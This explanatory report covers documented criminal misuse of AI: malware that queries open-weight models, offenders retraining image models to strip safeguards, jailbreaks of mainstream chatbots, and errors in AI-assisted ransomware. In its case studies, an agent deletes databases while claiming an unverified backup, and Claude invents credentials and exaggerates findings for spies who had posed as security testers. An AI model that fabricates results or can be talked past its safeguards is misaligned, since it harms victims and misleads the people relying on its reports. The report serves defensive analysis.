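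When many people search for the name of someone who has died, publishers rush out obituaries to attract the traffic. Mia Sato reported in The Verge in February 2024 that such obituaries appeared online after the death of Beth Mazur, who campaigned for people with a chronic illness. Some falsely claimed that her friend Brian Vastag had died too, and people who knew him read them. The publishers presumably didn't mean to hurt him, but didn't care whether the pages were true.

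An inaccurate guide to wild mushrooms could kill someone. In 2023, foragers' societies warned about books on Amazon that seemed to be AI-written. An unconfirmed, anonymous forum post the next year described a British family hospitalized after relying on one. Originality.ai tested 558 books about herbal remedies published between January and September 2025 and judged 82% to be probably AI-written. The company sells AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and an AI-written book can still be correct.

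In December 2025 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported on hundreds of videos that used altered footage of real doctors to sell supplements. One identifiable victim was David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who specialises in children's health. He found 14 such videos of himself on TikTok, including some in which he appeared to give advice about the menopause. These videos are closer to fraud than to careless publishing, because somebody had to choose a doctor and fabricate what he said.

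Few physical injuries from this material are on record. The documented harm is mostly distress, damaged reputations and wasted money. The material may rarely injure anyone, or injuries may go unrecorded because people who fall ill after following bad advice seldom know that an AI wrote it.

### Permissive models for vetted users

Companies can limit models that refuse less to customers with a legitimate need for them. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work, for individuals and teams who had passed its identity checks. Anthropic has similarly restricted Mythos to vetted organisations.

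The company behind such a model has loosened one safeguard and kept the others, including monitoring and account checks. A test that counted only refusals would still make the model look weakly safeguarded. The arrangement fails if a vetted user is careless or a thief takes over the account, and it shuts out honest people who can't prove what they do for a living. It also costs more than asking for a card number, which was the main check that X added on 8 January. A card payment helps identify a customer but doesn't show a good reason for wanting the images.

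### How these companies differ from criminals

Victims can find SpaceX, and a court can order it to hand over documents, pay damages or change its product. Because it sells shares, it also has to disclose bad news. Stanciuc notes that SpaceX told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, a month before the state sued. The seller of a criminal chatbot, by contrast, publishes no financial accounts and can start again under a new name.

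Undressing websites fall somewhere in between. ClothOff had customers, prices and a registered company, but the registration was in the British Virgin Islands, and the New Jersey teenager's lawyers believed the people running it were in Belarus. Months after filing the lawsuit, the lawyers were still trying to deliver the papers.

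## What misuse of open and uncensored models has been documented?

Unlike ClothOff's customers and operators, someone who downloads an open-weight model and misuses it at home leaves no payment records or company registration. Most evidence of such misuse therefore comes from people who see only part of it.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own customers' requests | Whatever people do with other companies' models or with downloaded ones |
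| Malware analysts | Programs that call a model while they run | Programs that a model helped to write beforehand |
| Police | Files on the devices they seize | Offenders they haven't caught |
| Abuse-image analysts | Images and posts that offenders share | Images that stay on one computer or travel through encrypted networks |
| Fraud victims | The message, voice or video that fooled them | Which model made it, and often whether a model did |
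| Forum researchers | What criminals write to each other in the open | Private groups, and people who keep quiet |

### What AI companies see

The most detailed accounts of criminal AI use come from AI companies that caught their own customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that somebody had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic also described a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude.

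OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam operations and covert propaganda campaigns. It concluded that these networks were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That estimate may well be right, but it covers only ChatGPT, and scammers have more reason than worried customers to use other AI systems.

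The next month, Google's security researchers reported on experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to evade virus scanners. Google could shut off the accounts involved because the malware depended on Google's service.

These reports all date from 2025, before the strongest open-weight models appeared. They can't show whether criminals prefer closed models, because people who run a private copy of a model don't appear in them. Google has a slightly wider view than the others because its staff also investigate break-ins at other organisations. Its November report included malware that called a model from Alibaba.

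### Malware that calls a model

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Somebody had uploaded early versions to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. The program contained plain-English instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write the malicious scripts while the program ran. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) notes that ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it might be unfinished.

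PromptLock turned out to be a university project. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete attack. ESET had identified the model correctly because the code named it, but nothing in the code showed that researchers had written it. It had no victims, but it shows that such ransomware is possible.

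On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found emails to government bodies with malware called LAMEHUG in an attachment. Some versions posed as an AI image generator. Once opened, the program sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba running on the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The model returned one-line Windows commands for gathering system information and documents, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attack methods. LAMEHUG ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

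The identification of the model is well supported, because a program that calls a model over the internet has to specify which one, and Splunk, a security company, found the calls to Hugging Face when it analysed a sample. The sender of the emails is less certain. Security Affairs' *LameHug* quotes CERT-UA's statement that it linked them to APT28 with "a moderate level of confidence". Western governments regard APT28 as part of Russian military intelligence, so LAMEHUG is probably espionage rather than ordinary crime.

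LAMEHUG used an open-weight model, but no one has shown that it was uncensored. The attackers called the standard version on someone else's servers, so they gave up the privacy of running it on their own machines. In principle, Hugging Face could have logged or blocked the requests.

A case from early 2026 involved both an open-weight model and a closed one. Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, so the intruder did not need to discover any new flaws. Amazon said that the intruder used at least two commercial AI services. An independent researcher identified them as DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, and Claude, based on files the intruder had left on an exposed server.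 Without those files, investigators might only have suspected that AI was involved.

Other reports from 2026 are harder to interpret. The automated attack on Taiwan's government that Axios reported in August used open-source agents. But open-source agent software can call a closed model, so the software alone does not show which model the attackers used.

Identifying the model is even harder when a criminal uses it to write malware in advance, because the finished program doesn't need to contact the model and so doesn't contain its name. Analysts can look for signs of AI authorship, such as unusually tidy comments, but these don't show whether Claude, DeepSeek or an uncensored copy of Qwen wrote the code. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind some criminal chatbots by comparing many of their answers, but an investigator with one malicious file can't do that. The documented cases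 are therefore mostly malware that calls a model as it runs, which may be much rarer than malware that a model helped to write.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that offenders alter open-weight models concerns images rather than text. A technical report by the EU's police agency, Europol (2026), describes how people on dark-web forums adapt open image models, mainly from the companies Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. These models have some safeguards against illegal images, which offenders weaken or bypass through further training. Offenders also make small add-on files that teach a model to depict a particular act or child. They share the results along with tutorials, so beginners can use the work of more skilled members.

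Europol knows which models the offenders use because the offenders discuss them. One forum devoted to AI-generated abuse imagery had over 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March 2026, though some people may have several accounts. Its rules forbid requests for online image generators, and members advise each other to run models only on their own computers.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine abuse imagery in order to get it removed, has seen the same pattern. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for these offenders. IWF analysts found forum members warning each other away from services such as Grok's image generator, because the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban people for trying to use such services. Prison is a far greater loss than a banned account, which would explain why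 abuse forums insist on local models while many fraudsters don't.

The IWF found 202 altered models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. Some could produce likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight, and images of the abuse have circulated ever since. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those images to make new ones. Analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never happened.

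IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 increase in realistic AI images and videos at 14%, which implies a 2024 total of about 7,000. For the same year, IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many images. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the year's totals for abuse imagery of every kind.

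| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Confirmed reports of abuse imagery of every kind | 291,730 | 312,030 |

The IWF stresses that videos increased by 26,385%, but the percentage is so large mostly because the count started at 13. The more useful finding is that realistic video went from almost nonexistent to common within a year. The number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. This doesn't necessarily mean that offenders made fewer, because the count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports.

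AI-generated imagery is still rare, appearing in about one in 640 confirmed reports in 2025. The share is higher for video. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* counts 63,682 criminal videos, so the AI-generated ones make up about 5%. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most extreme category under British law, compared with 43% of the others.

Nobody knows how many of the 8,029 images and videos came from altered open-weight models. Files sometimes contain hidden data naming the model that made them, but offenders can remove it and advise each other to do so. The IWF's judgement that open models dominate comes mainly from reading forums whose members care a lot about anonymity. A study of those forums would miss people who were evidently less careful, such as those who made sexualised images of children with Grok in public on X.

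The total is also an undercount, since much of the material never leaves an offender's computer or moves only through encrypted networks. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, alleging that evidence from his devices showed he had made thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open-weight model. He had come to the authorities' attention after Instagram reported him for sending such images to a child, and perhaps nobody would have known about them if he had kept them to himself.

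British children can use a service called Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures are weak evidence of how often uncensored models are misused, because some of the fakes may come from ordinary photo editing and others from undressing apps that run on a company's servers.

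### Losses from fraud

The best-known official figure for AI-related fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Its report for 2025 (IC3, 2026) has a separate section on AI. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses.

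The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses, account for $632 million of the $893 million lost in AI-related complaints, so the higher average does not show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable.

The FBI defines "AI-related" loosely, going by what complainants write and the keywords they use, according to a statement it gave The Register that Shadow AI Watch quoted. This would miss victims who received a fluent email and never suspected that a model wrote it, and there could be a great many of them. The FBI acknowledges that the true number may be higher.

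SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) goes further and calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". But the definition could also inflate the total. Many investment scams promise profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist. If the victim mentions the program, the complaint may count as AI-related even though the criminal used no AI. Other victims may blame a deepfake when they spoke to a real person. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but a keyword can't establish that AI was used. Nobody has measured whether the overcount or the undercount is larger.

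Even a perfect count would not separate open-weight models from closed ones, because victims can't tell which model was used to fool them. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes how fraud gangs use AI but doesn't put a monetary figure on it. The gangs use models to write scripts for call-centre workers and help with programming, and they use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a human takes over. Europol calls the dark web an important hub for models altered to remove ethical constraints. But in its discussion of fraud, it cites industry intelligence that criminals frequently rely on public models and jailbreak them. Both can be true if altered models are easy to find but most fraudsters don't need them.

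### What criminals write to each other

The most thorough case for scepticism comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's forum study. Hughes and colleagues searched the centre's archive for terms such as "Claude", "LLM" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

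Of the 3,203 threads, the researchers took 300 at random and another 300 spread across topics. For the other 2,603, they asked gpt-oss-20b, the same language model that PromptLock used, to find threads about AI-assisted programming and hacking. About 80% of its choices were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. Its choices were also mostly long conversations about programming, which on their own would have given a misleading picture of what criminals do with AI. The random threads revealed more common uses that the model had not been asked to find.

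Those uses were mostly mundane, such as filling websites with AI-written text to earn advertising money, running automated social media accounts, selling AI-written e-books, and keeping up conversations in romance scams. Even these took a lot of human work, because search engines and social networks penalise obvious automation. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in model. Forum members often discussed uncensored chatbots, but mainly to ask for free access or speculate about the future. Many who had tried them were unimpressed.

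A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud and hacking communities on the dark-web forum Dread. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, mentioned AI. The hacking community produced 62% of these mentions, while the bank fraud community produced three and the money laundering community produced five.

The researchers conclude that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, but that word is too strong for a topic that appears in 1% of posts even in the hacking community. Their evidence of growth is better, since mentions per month rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. Their search terms included Meta's Llama but neither DeepSeek nor Qwen, so the count probably misses some discussion of the open-weight models that matter most here. It may also understate everyday use, because someone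 who has a chatbot tidy up a fraudulent email every day has no particular reason to mention it on a forum.

The main weakness of all such research is that people who have found a profitable method have a reason to keep it to themselves, and Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join. The researchers reply that successful techniques normally create a secondary market in tools, guides and customer support. They looked for one and found very little, apart from trade in accounts and jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots. This is a good argument about techniques that criminals usually sell to each other, but a weaker one about a gang that would rather use a method than sell it.

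The study's evidence about safeguards complicates the sceptical conclusion. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some switched to jailbreaks for downloaded models, which keep working because nobody can update the copy. But they found those models slow, demanding on hardware and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who had set out to write a critical paper, concluded that safeguards were making misuse at scale harder for beginners.

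If that is right, adoption was limited up to 2025 partly because only well-guarded models were good. Open-weight models have since improved greatly. The researchers added 575 threads from an updated sample running to 10 July 2026, and found that forum members had taken up Claude for general programming from January onwards, much as ordinary software companies had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. But the update ends only weeks after GLM-5.2's release and before GLM-5.3 existed, so it can't show what criminals do when a downloaded model is nearly as good as a hosted one.

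### Would the crimes have happened without an uncensored model?

The documented malware could probably have worked without a weakly safeguarded model. LAMEHUG's prompts were fixed in advance, so its developers could have put the finished commands in the program instead. Having the model write them may have helped the program get past virus scanners that look for known commands. Better safety training might not have stopped it either, because honest system administrators also ask for commands that list a computer's settings or copy documents. The firewall intruder and the extortionist who attacked 17 organisations both got a long way with Claude, although Anthropic had tried hard to prevent such misuse. The intruder also used DeepSeek, while the extortionist used only Claude, as far as Anthropic reported.

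Uncensored models may still be useful to hackers, despite these cases. Anthropic eventually noticed the extortionist using its model and banned the accounts. With a private model, the same person might have continued for much longer. That would be a harm of weak safeguards even if the individual break-ins looked the same.

The role of uncensored models in fraud is harder to judge, because almost any model will do much of a fraudster's work, such as writing a polite letter. AI is also only one of the things that allow fraud to grow. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians whose service used 40,000 SIM cards to provide phone numbers for registering online accounts. According to Europol, customers used it to create more than 49 million accounts, which they used for fraud and other crimes. Either an uncensored model or an ordinary one could have written messages for those accounts, but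 neither could have supplied the phone numbers. The FBI's figure doesn't show how much of the $893 million in fraud would have happened without uncensored models, or even without AI.

Altered models most clearly made a difference in abuse imagery. The offenders on these forums had reason to fear hosted services and took the trouble to retrain models they could run in private. Without such models, some would presumably have exchanged existing images, edited photographs by hand or risked using a service like Grok. None of these is a full substitute. Hand editing could not have produced thousands of realistic videos, and a hosted service that let customers train a model on pictures of a known victim might have caught them. The evidence doesn't show how large the difference was, since nobody knows how many offenders would have settled for the alternatives.

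Prices might eventually help to measure how much safeguards matter. Hughes and colleagues found an advertisement from spring 2023 in which a seller offered to turn a picture of any woman into a nude for $1, or 90 pictures for $75. They suggest tracking such prices over time, because customers pay a specialist only while ordinary tools refuse to make these images. If safeguards matter, the price should fall when a capable model with weak safeguards becomes available, and hold steady where mainstream services keep refusing.

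## What errors have criminals' AI systems made?

In the attacks on firewalls and government offices, AI mostly did what its operators wanted. Fewer public reports describe criminals' AI systems making mistakes, and nearly all of those concern hacking. Security companies analyze malicious programs and publish their findings, whereas a voice chatbot that fails during a scam call probably leaves nothing to study. Researchers have documented five cases well enough to examine, though AI may not have been involved in two of them.

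### VECT

Extortionists who encrypt a victim's files need to be able to decrypt them, because that is what the victim pays for. With VECT, a ransomware program that appeared on a Russian-language crime forum in December 2025, they often can't. The group behind it lets other criminals, known as affiliates, use the program in their own attacks. Gangs usually choose affiliates by reputation or charge them a fee, but this group agreed with the crime forum BreachForums to give every registered member access. Researchers at the security company Check Point used a forum account to build the versions for Windows, Linux and servers that host virtual machines, then analyzed them. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) reports that all three permanently destroy part of every file larger than 131,072 bytes (128 kilobytes).

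The program loses its nonces. VECT uses a standard cipher called ChaCha20, which turns a secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits and combines that stream with the file. Combining the result with the same stream again restores the original. If a program used the same stream for two pieces of data, somebody could learn a lot about both by comparing the results. The cipher therefore also takes a nonce (a "number used once"), which makes the stream different each time. A nonce doesn't have to be secret, and programs normally store it beside the encrypted data. Decrypting the data requires both the key and the nonce.

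Guessing a missing nonce is hopeless. VECT's nonces are 12 bytes long, so there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a computer trying a trillion per second would take about 2.5 billion years to try them all.

VECT encrypts the whole of any file of 128 kilobytes or less using one nonce and saves that nonce at the end, so the gang can reverse the encryption. It treats a larger file as four equal parts and encrypts up to 32,768 bytes at the start of each, using a fresh random nonce each time. But it stores each nonce in the same 12-byte space in memory, overwriting the one before, so it saves only the last nonce when all four parts are done.

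A one-megabyte file has 1,048,576 bytes, so each quarter is 262,144 bytes long:

| Where the encrypted piece starts | Bytes encrypted | Nonce saved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 0 | 32,768 | No | Lost |
| Byte 262,144 | 32,768 | No | Lost |
| Byte 524,288 | 32,768 | No | Lost |
| Byte 786,432 | 32,768 | Yes | The gang can decrypt it |

In a file of 1,048,576 bytes, VECT encrypts four pieces totaling 131,072 bytes, an eighth of the file, and leaves the rest unencrypted. Three of the four pieces, 98,304 bytes or 9.4% of the file, cannot be recovered.

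This loss is much smaller than Check Point's text suggests. It stays at 98,304 bytes as files get bigger, which is less than 0.01% of a one-gigabyte file. The text describes the first three quarters of every large file as unrecoverable, but that is true only of files just above the threshold, where the four encrypted pieces cover almost everything.

Even a small loss can ruin a file, because one of the missing pieces is at the beginning, where many types of file keep the information a program needs to open the rest. A specialist could probably rescue most of a long text file, and perhaps much of a database, but a damaged compressed file may be worthless. Check Point calls VECT a wiper, meaning software that destroys data beyond recovery, which is a fair description for a victim hoping to buy back working files.

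VECT's ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as proof that the gang can do it. Files under the threshold do decrypt, so a cautious victim could run this test successfully, pay, and only then discover that the important files are damaged. The developers may have missed the fault themselves because they tested the program only on small files. That would explain why it was in every version Check Point examined, including one older than VECT 2.0.

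It isn't clear that many people have lost files this way. In April 2026 the group's website listed two victims, both reached through a partner gang that had hidden malware in popular software packages. Check Point found the fault by studying the program, so its report shows what VECT does to a file but not how many files it has ruined.

The evidence that AI wrote VECT is thin. The Linux and server versions check a computer's language and time zone and stop if it seems to be in one of several former Soviet states. Many gangs used to include such a check, but most took Ukraine off the list of protected countries around the start of the war with Russia in 2022. VECT's list still includes Ukraine. Check Point suggests that either a language model wrote the check, having learned from text that grouped Ukraine with the other countries, or the developers reused old code. The group claims to have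 built everything from scratch, which would count against the second theory, but its word is weak evidence. Even if a model wrote the list of countries, a person may have written the encryption.

VECT has many other faults, and most of them hurt only the gang:

- Affiliates can choose between fast and thorough encryption, but the program ignores the choice.
- A routine meant to hide text inside the Linux version scrambles it twice, which turns it back into readable text.
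- The Windows version contains three checks for security researchers' tools and never runs any of them.
- On a computer with eight processors, it starts 48 encrypting and scanning tasks at once. They get in each other's way and slow the attack down.

Check Point regards these as the work of people who know what professional ransomware should contain but struggle to build it. That description would fit an amateur programmer whether or not they used an AI assistant.

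### Sicarii

Another ransomware program from December 2025, Sicarii, loses the key needed to recover victims' data. Gangs generally use a pair of keys, and data encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the private one. A competent gang makes the pair in advance, puts the public key in its program and keeps the private key safe. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports that the security company Halcyon found that Sicarii instead makes a new pair on the victim's computer every time it runs, uses it to encrypt the data, and discards the private key, so the gang never receives a copy. Halcyon advised victims not to pay.

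Halcyon "assesses with moderate confidence that the developers may have used AI-assisted tooling", and adds that this could have contributed to the mistake. It remains possible that the developers didn't use AI tools, or that the tools had nothing to do with the lost key.

Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the gang used AI to write its encryption. In conversations the paper describes, the gang's main spokesman said that AI tools had helped build the website where the gang publishes stolen data. Writing encryption is a different job, but somebody who used AI for the website may well have used it for the encryption too.

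Inexperience could also explain the error, even if AI played no part. The spokesman asked for ransomware in public group chats. One account uploaded about 250 files, most of them apparently versions of Sicarii, to the file-checking website VirusTotal. The files included source code from before the gang announced itself. Security companies watch VirusTotal, so an experienced criminal would avoid uploading unfinished work there.

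It is also unclear which versions have the fault. Check Point analysed the program in January and judged that it could encrypt files as ransomware should. Its report describes a new random key for each file and does not mention a discarded private key. Many versions exist, so the two companies may have analysed different ones.

The number of people harmed is just as uncertain. The spokesman claimed that three to six victims had paid within about a month, one after negotiating the price down to about $10,000 for about five computers. If that is true and they had the faulty version, they got nothing for their money. But by mid-January the gang had named only one victim, a Greek manufacturer, and the spokesman called that attack "just a test".

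Halcyon treats the discarded key as a coding error, which is probably right given how badly the gang did other things. But the gang may have discarded it deliberately. Sicarii also installs a script that damages the files a computer needs to start and then wipes its disks, which is odd if the gang intends to sell victims their data back. The gang presents itself as Israeli, in poor Hebrew, and Check Point suspects that this identity is false. If the gang's real aim was political, or simply destruction, it didn't need a working key.

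### JADEPUFFER

The developers of VECT and Sicarii had a chance to test their programs before anybody used them. The extortion agent that Sysdig named JADEPUFFER wrote its encryption code during the attack and immediately ran it on a victim's only copy of the data.

Clark describes an agent that entered through an unpatched server, collected passwords, and moved on to another organisation's database server. There it made encrypted copies of the 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals along with their history. The code displayed the random encryption key but never saved it. The agent corrected its own mistakes, so it evidently read its programs' output, and a log on the operator's side could conceivably contain the key. Sysdig could not see the operator's set-up and treats the key as lost.

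The key would have restored only the configuration records. The agent then deleted entire databases, with a comment in its code that the data was "already backed up" to a particular server. Sysdig found no evidence that anything had been copied there. The agent may have invented the backup or made it by a route that Sysdig couldn't see.

The ransom note was wrong about the encryption. It named AES-256, the 256-bit version of a standard cipher, but the database's built-in function uses the 128-bit version by default. This makes no practical difference to the victim, because neither key could feasibly be guessed. More seriously, the note listed customer data and personal information as encrypted. The code that Sysdig published encrypts only the configuration records, and the agent deleted the customer databases it mentioned. A victim who believed the note might have paid to unlock data that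 no longer existed.

The payment address in the note is stranger still. It is the standard example of its type in documentation for Bitcoin developers, so it appears all over the text from which language models learn. It is also a real wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over its history and whose owner moves every deposit elsewhere immediately. Sysdig leaves two explanations open:

1. The model reproduced the address from its training data, and the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there.
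2. The operator controls the wallet and gave its address to the agent.

The first explanation seems likelier, because the second requires the extortionist to own one of the best-known example addresses in Bitcoin. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* also favours the first. If it is correct, a payment would have gone to someone with no decryption key and no connection to the crime, and the operator could not have made money from the ransom note as written.

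Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, presents a different view, from the security company Expel. Her colleague Aaron Walton objects that coverage of the attack focused on the model and forgot the person directing it. Walton thinks that person was unskilled because they let a model encrypt a system without making sure it stored the keys. Scholes also lists "no bitcoin address for extortion" among the signs of an amateur, but according to Sysdig's report, the note did contain an address. Walton says the operator didn't provide "their" address, which is accurate if the wallet was a stranger's.

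Sysdig has since largely conceded that a human directed the attack. AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human* reports that, according to Clark, a person chose the victim, set up the servers for the attack and supplied stolen login details. The agent did the technical work from break-in to ransom note, but it didn't make the decision to extort the victim.

Walton is right that the operator is to blame for the crime. But the lost key looks like a failure by both operator and agent, and neither caught the other's oversight. An experienced extortionist would have told the agent to save the key, or given it a tested program to run. A capable assistant should also save the key without being told, because a ransom demand makes no sense without a working key.

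The evidence that a model carried out the attack is good, though it all comes from one company, Sysdig, which sells products that detect such attacks. The agent's throwaway code was full of comments explaining its reasons, which people rarely write in such code. After one failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to diagnose the cause and send a 15-line correction. It also responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The Decoder noted that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account. In October, Brandefense (2026), another security company, still described it as a single vendor's report. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the operator had returned in July with ransomware aimed at AI models.

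### The attack on British schools

Errors made during a break-in can have milder effects. Between 10 and 19 September 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware gang 3AM attacked a group of schools in Britain. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker reached 50 computers, encrypted 37 of them and copied 40 financial files. The attacker intended all of the schools' losses.

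Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, thinks that a person and a language model shared the work. One clue was that the attacker tried to connect to the schools' backup software using a port (a numbered channel for network connections) and a login method that don't match the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, calls this mistake typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual. A model trained on thousands of pages about similar products can easily produce a plausible but wrong port number, but so can a tired human, so the error alone would prove very little.

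The timing is better evidence that a model was involved. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, then repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker changed one small part, and 47 seconds after that tried a complete rewrite for a different tool. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction. Over nine retries, the gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker had changed. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model dealt with the failures. The attacker's scripts also had numbered revisions and labelled their own output, as model-written code often does.

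A skilled person with several versions of a command ready to paste could produce part of this pattern. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model was involved, where it ran, or whether someone was copying text back and forth by hand. The evidence that AI was used is therefore weaker than in the JADEPUFFER attack, but much stronger than for VECT or Sicarii.

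The wrong port did little to protect the schools. The attacker still obtained passwords stored in the backup system, and a failed connection delays an attacker by less than two minutes if a model is ready with another attempt. For encryption, the attacker used 3AM's existing program, which has been around since at least February 2023 and was safer for the gang than having a model write a new one. The model could therefore make many mistakes without risking the loss of a key.

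### Invented findings in an espionage campaign

Anthropic can say much more about its model's errors, because the attackers used Claude through its service and left a record of their requests. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group claimed to Claude to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, then had it look for weaknesses, break in and sort through stolen data at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

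Claude frequently exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. These errors mainly hurt the spies, who couldn't log in with the false details and had to check Claude's results before relying on them. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

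It is hard to tell how much the invented findings hindered the group, because Anthropic gives no error rate and does not report how many of the failed break-ins were due to them. It estimates that people did only 10 to 20% of the work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Nobody can carefully check four hours of hacking in ten minutes, so either the group accepted a lot on trust or the checking took more human time than Anthropic's figures indicate.

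Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubt how much Claude did alone. The evidence that Claude was involved is still the strongest of the five cases. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present Claude as capable, so its admission that Claude made things up is fairly believable. The models of 2026 are much better at hacking and may make up less. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, and one from September 2025 would not be much of a guide to attacks today.

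### Which errors hurt victims?

Attackers tend to notice an error quickly when it stops an attack from working, and the person or the model then tries something else. The most damaging errors gave no warning. JADEPUFFER's agent fixed a failed login within 31 seconds but never fixed the loss of the encryption key, because the attack still seemed to have worked. The encryption had run, the records were unreadable, and the ransom note was in place. VECT also appears to work perfectly until somebody tries to decrypt a large file.

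| Error | Who bears the cost | Do human programmers make it? | Evidence of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VECT saves one nonce out of four | Victims, including those who pay | Yes | Weak |
| Sicarii discards the private key | Victims, including those who pay | Yes | Weak |
| JADEPUFFER's agent doesn't save its key | The victim | Yes, if careless | Good, from one company |
| The agent's note gives an example payment address, if that is what happened | A victim who pays, and the operator | Rarely | Good, from one company |
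| The 3AM attacker uses the wrong port and login method | The attacker, slightly | Yes | Moderate |
| Claude reports passwords that don't work | The spies, who have to check | Rarely in this form | Strong |

The errors that spare victims mostly happen before any damage is done. For example, the attack programs that criminal chatbots wrote for researchers in 2023 failed against real call-centre software. Once an attacker is inside and has started encrypting or deleting, a mistake is more likely to add to the damage. There are exceptions, such as VECT, which runs too many tasks at once. This slows the encryption and gives defenders slightly longer to react.

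Human programmers made very similar mistakes long before language models could write code. In 2014 the security company Symantec reported that the ransomware CryptoDefense created its keys on the victim's computer and left a copy of the private key there, so victims could decrypt their own files. Sicarii also creates its keys on the victim's computer, but it discards the private key. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, was designed to give each victim a separate payment address, but a bug made it show everyone the same three, so its operators could not easily tell who had paid. In 2019 another security company, Emsisoft, found that the decryption tool from the gang behind Ryuk cut the last byte off some large files, which ruined certain types of file.

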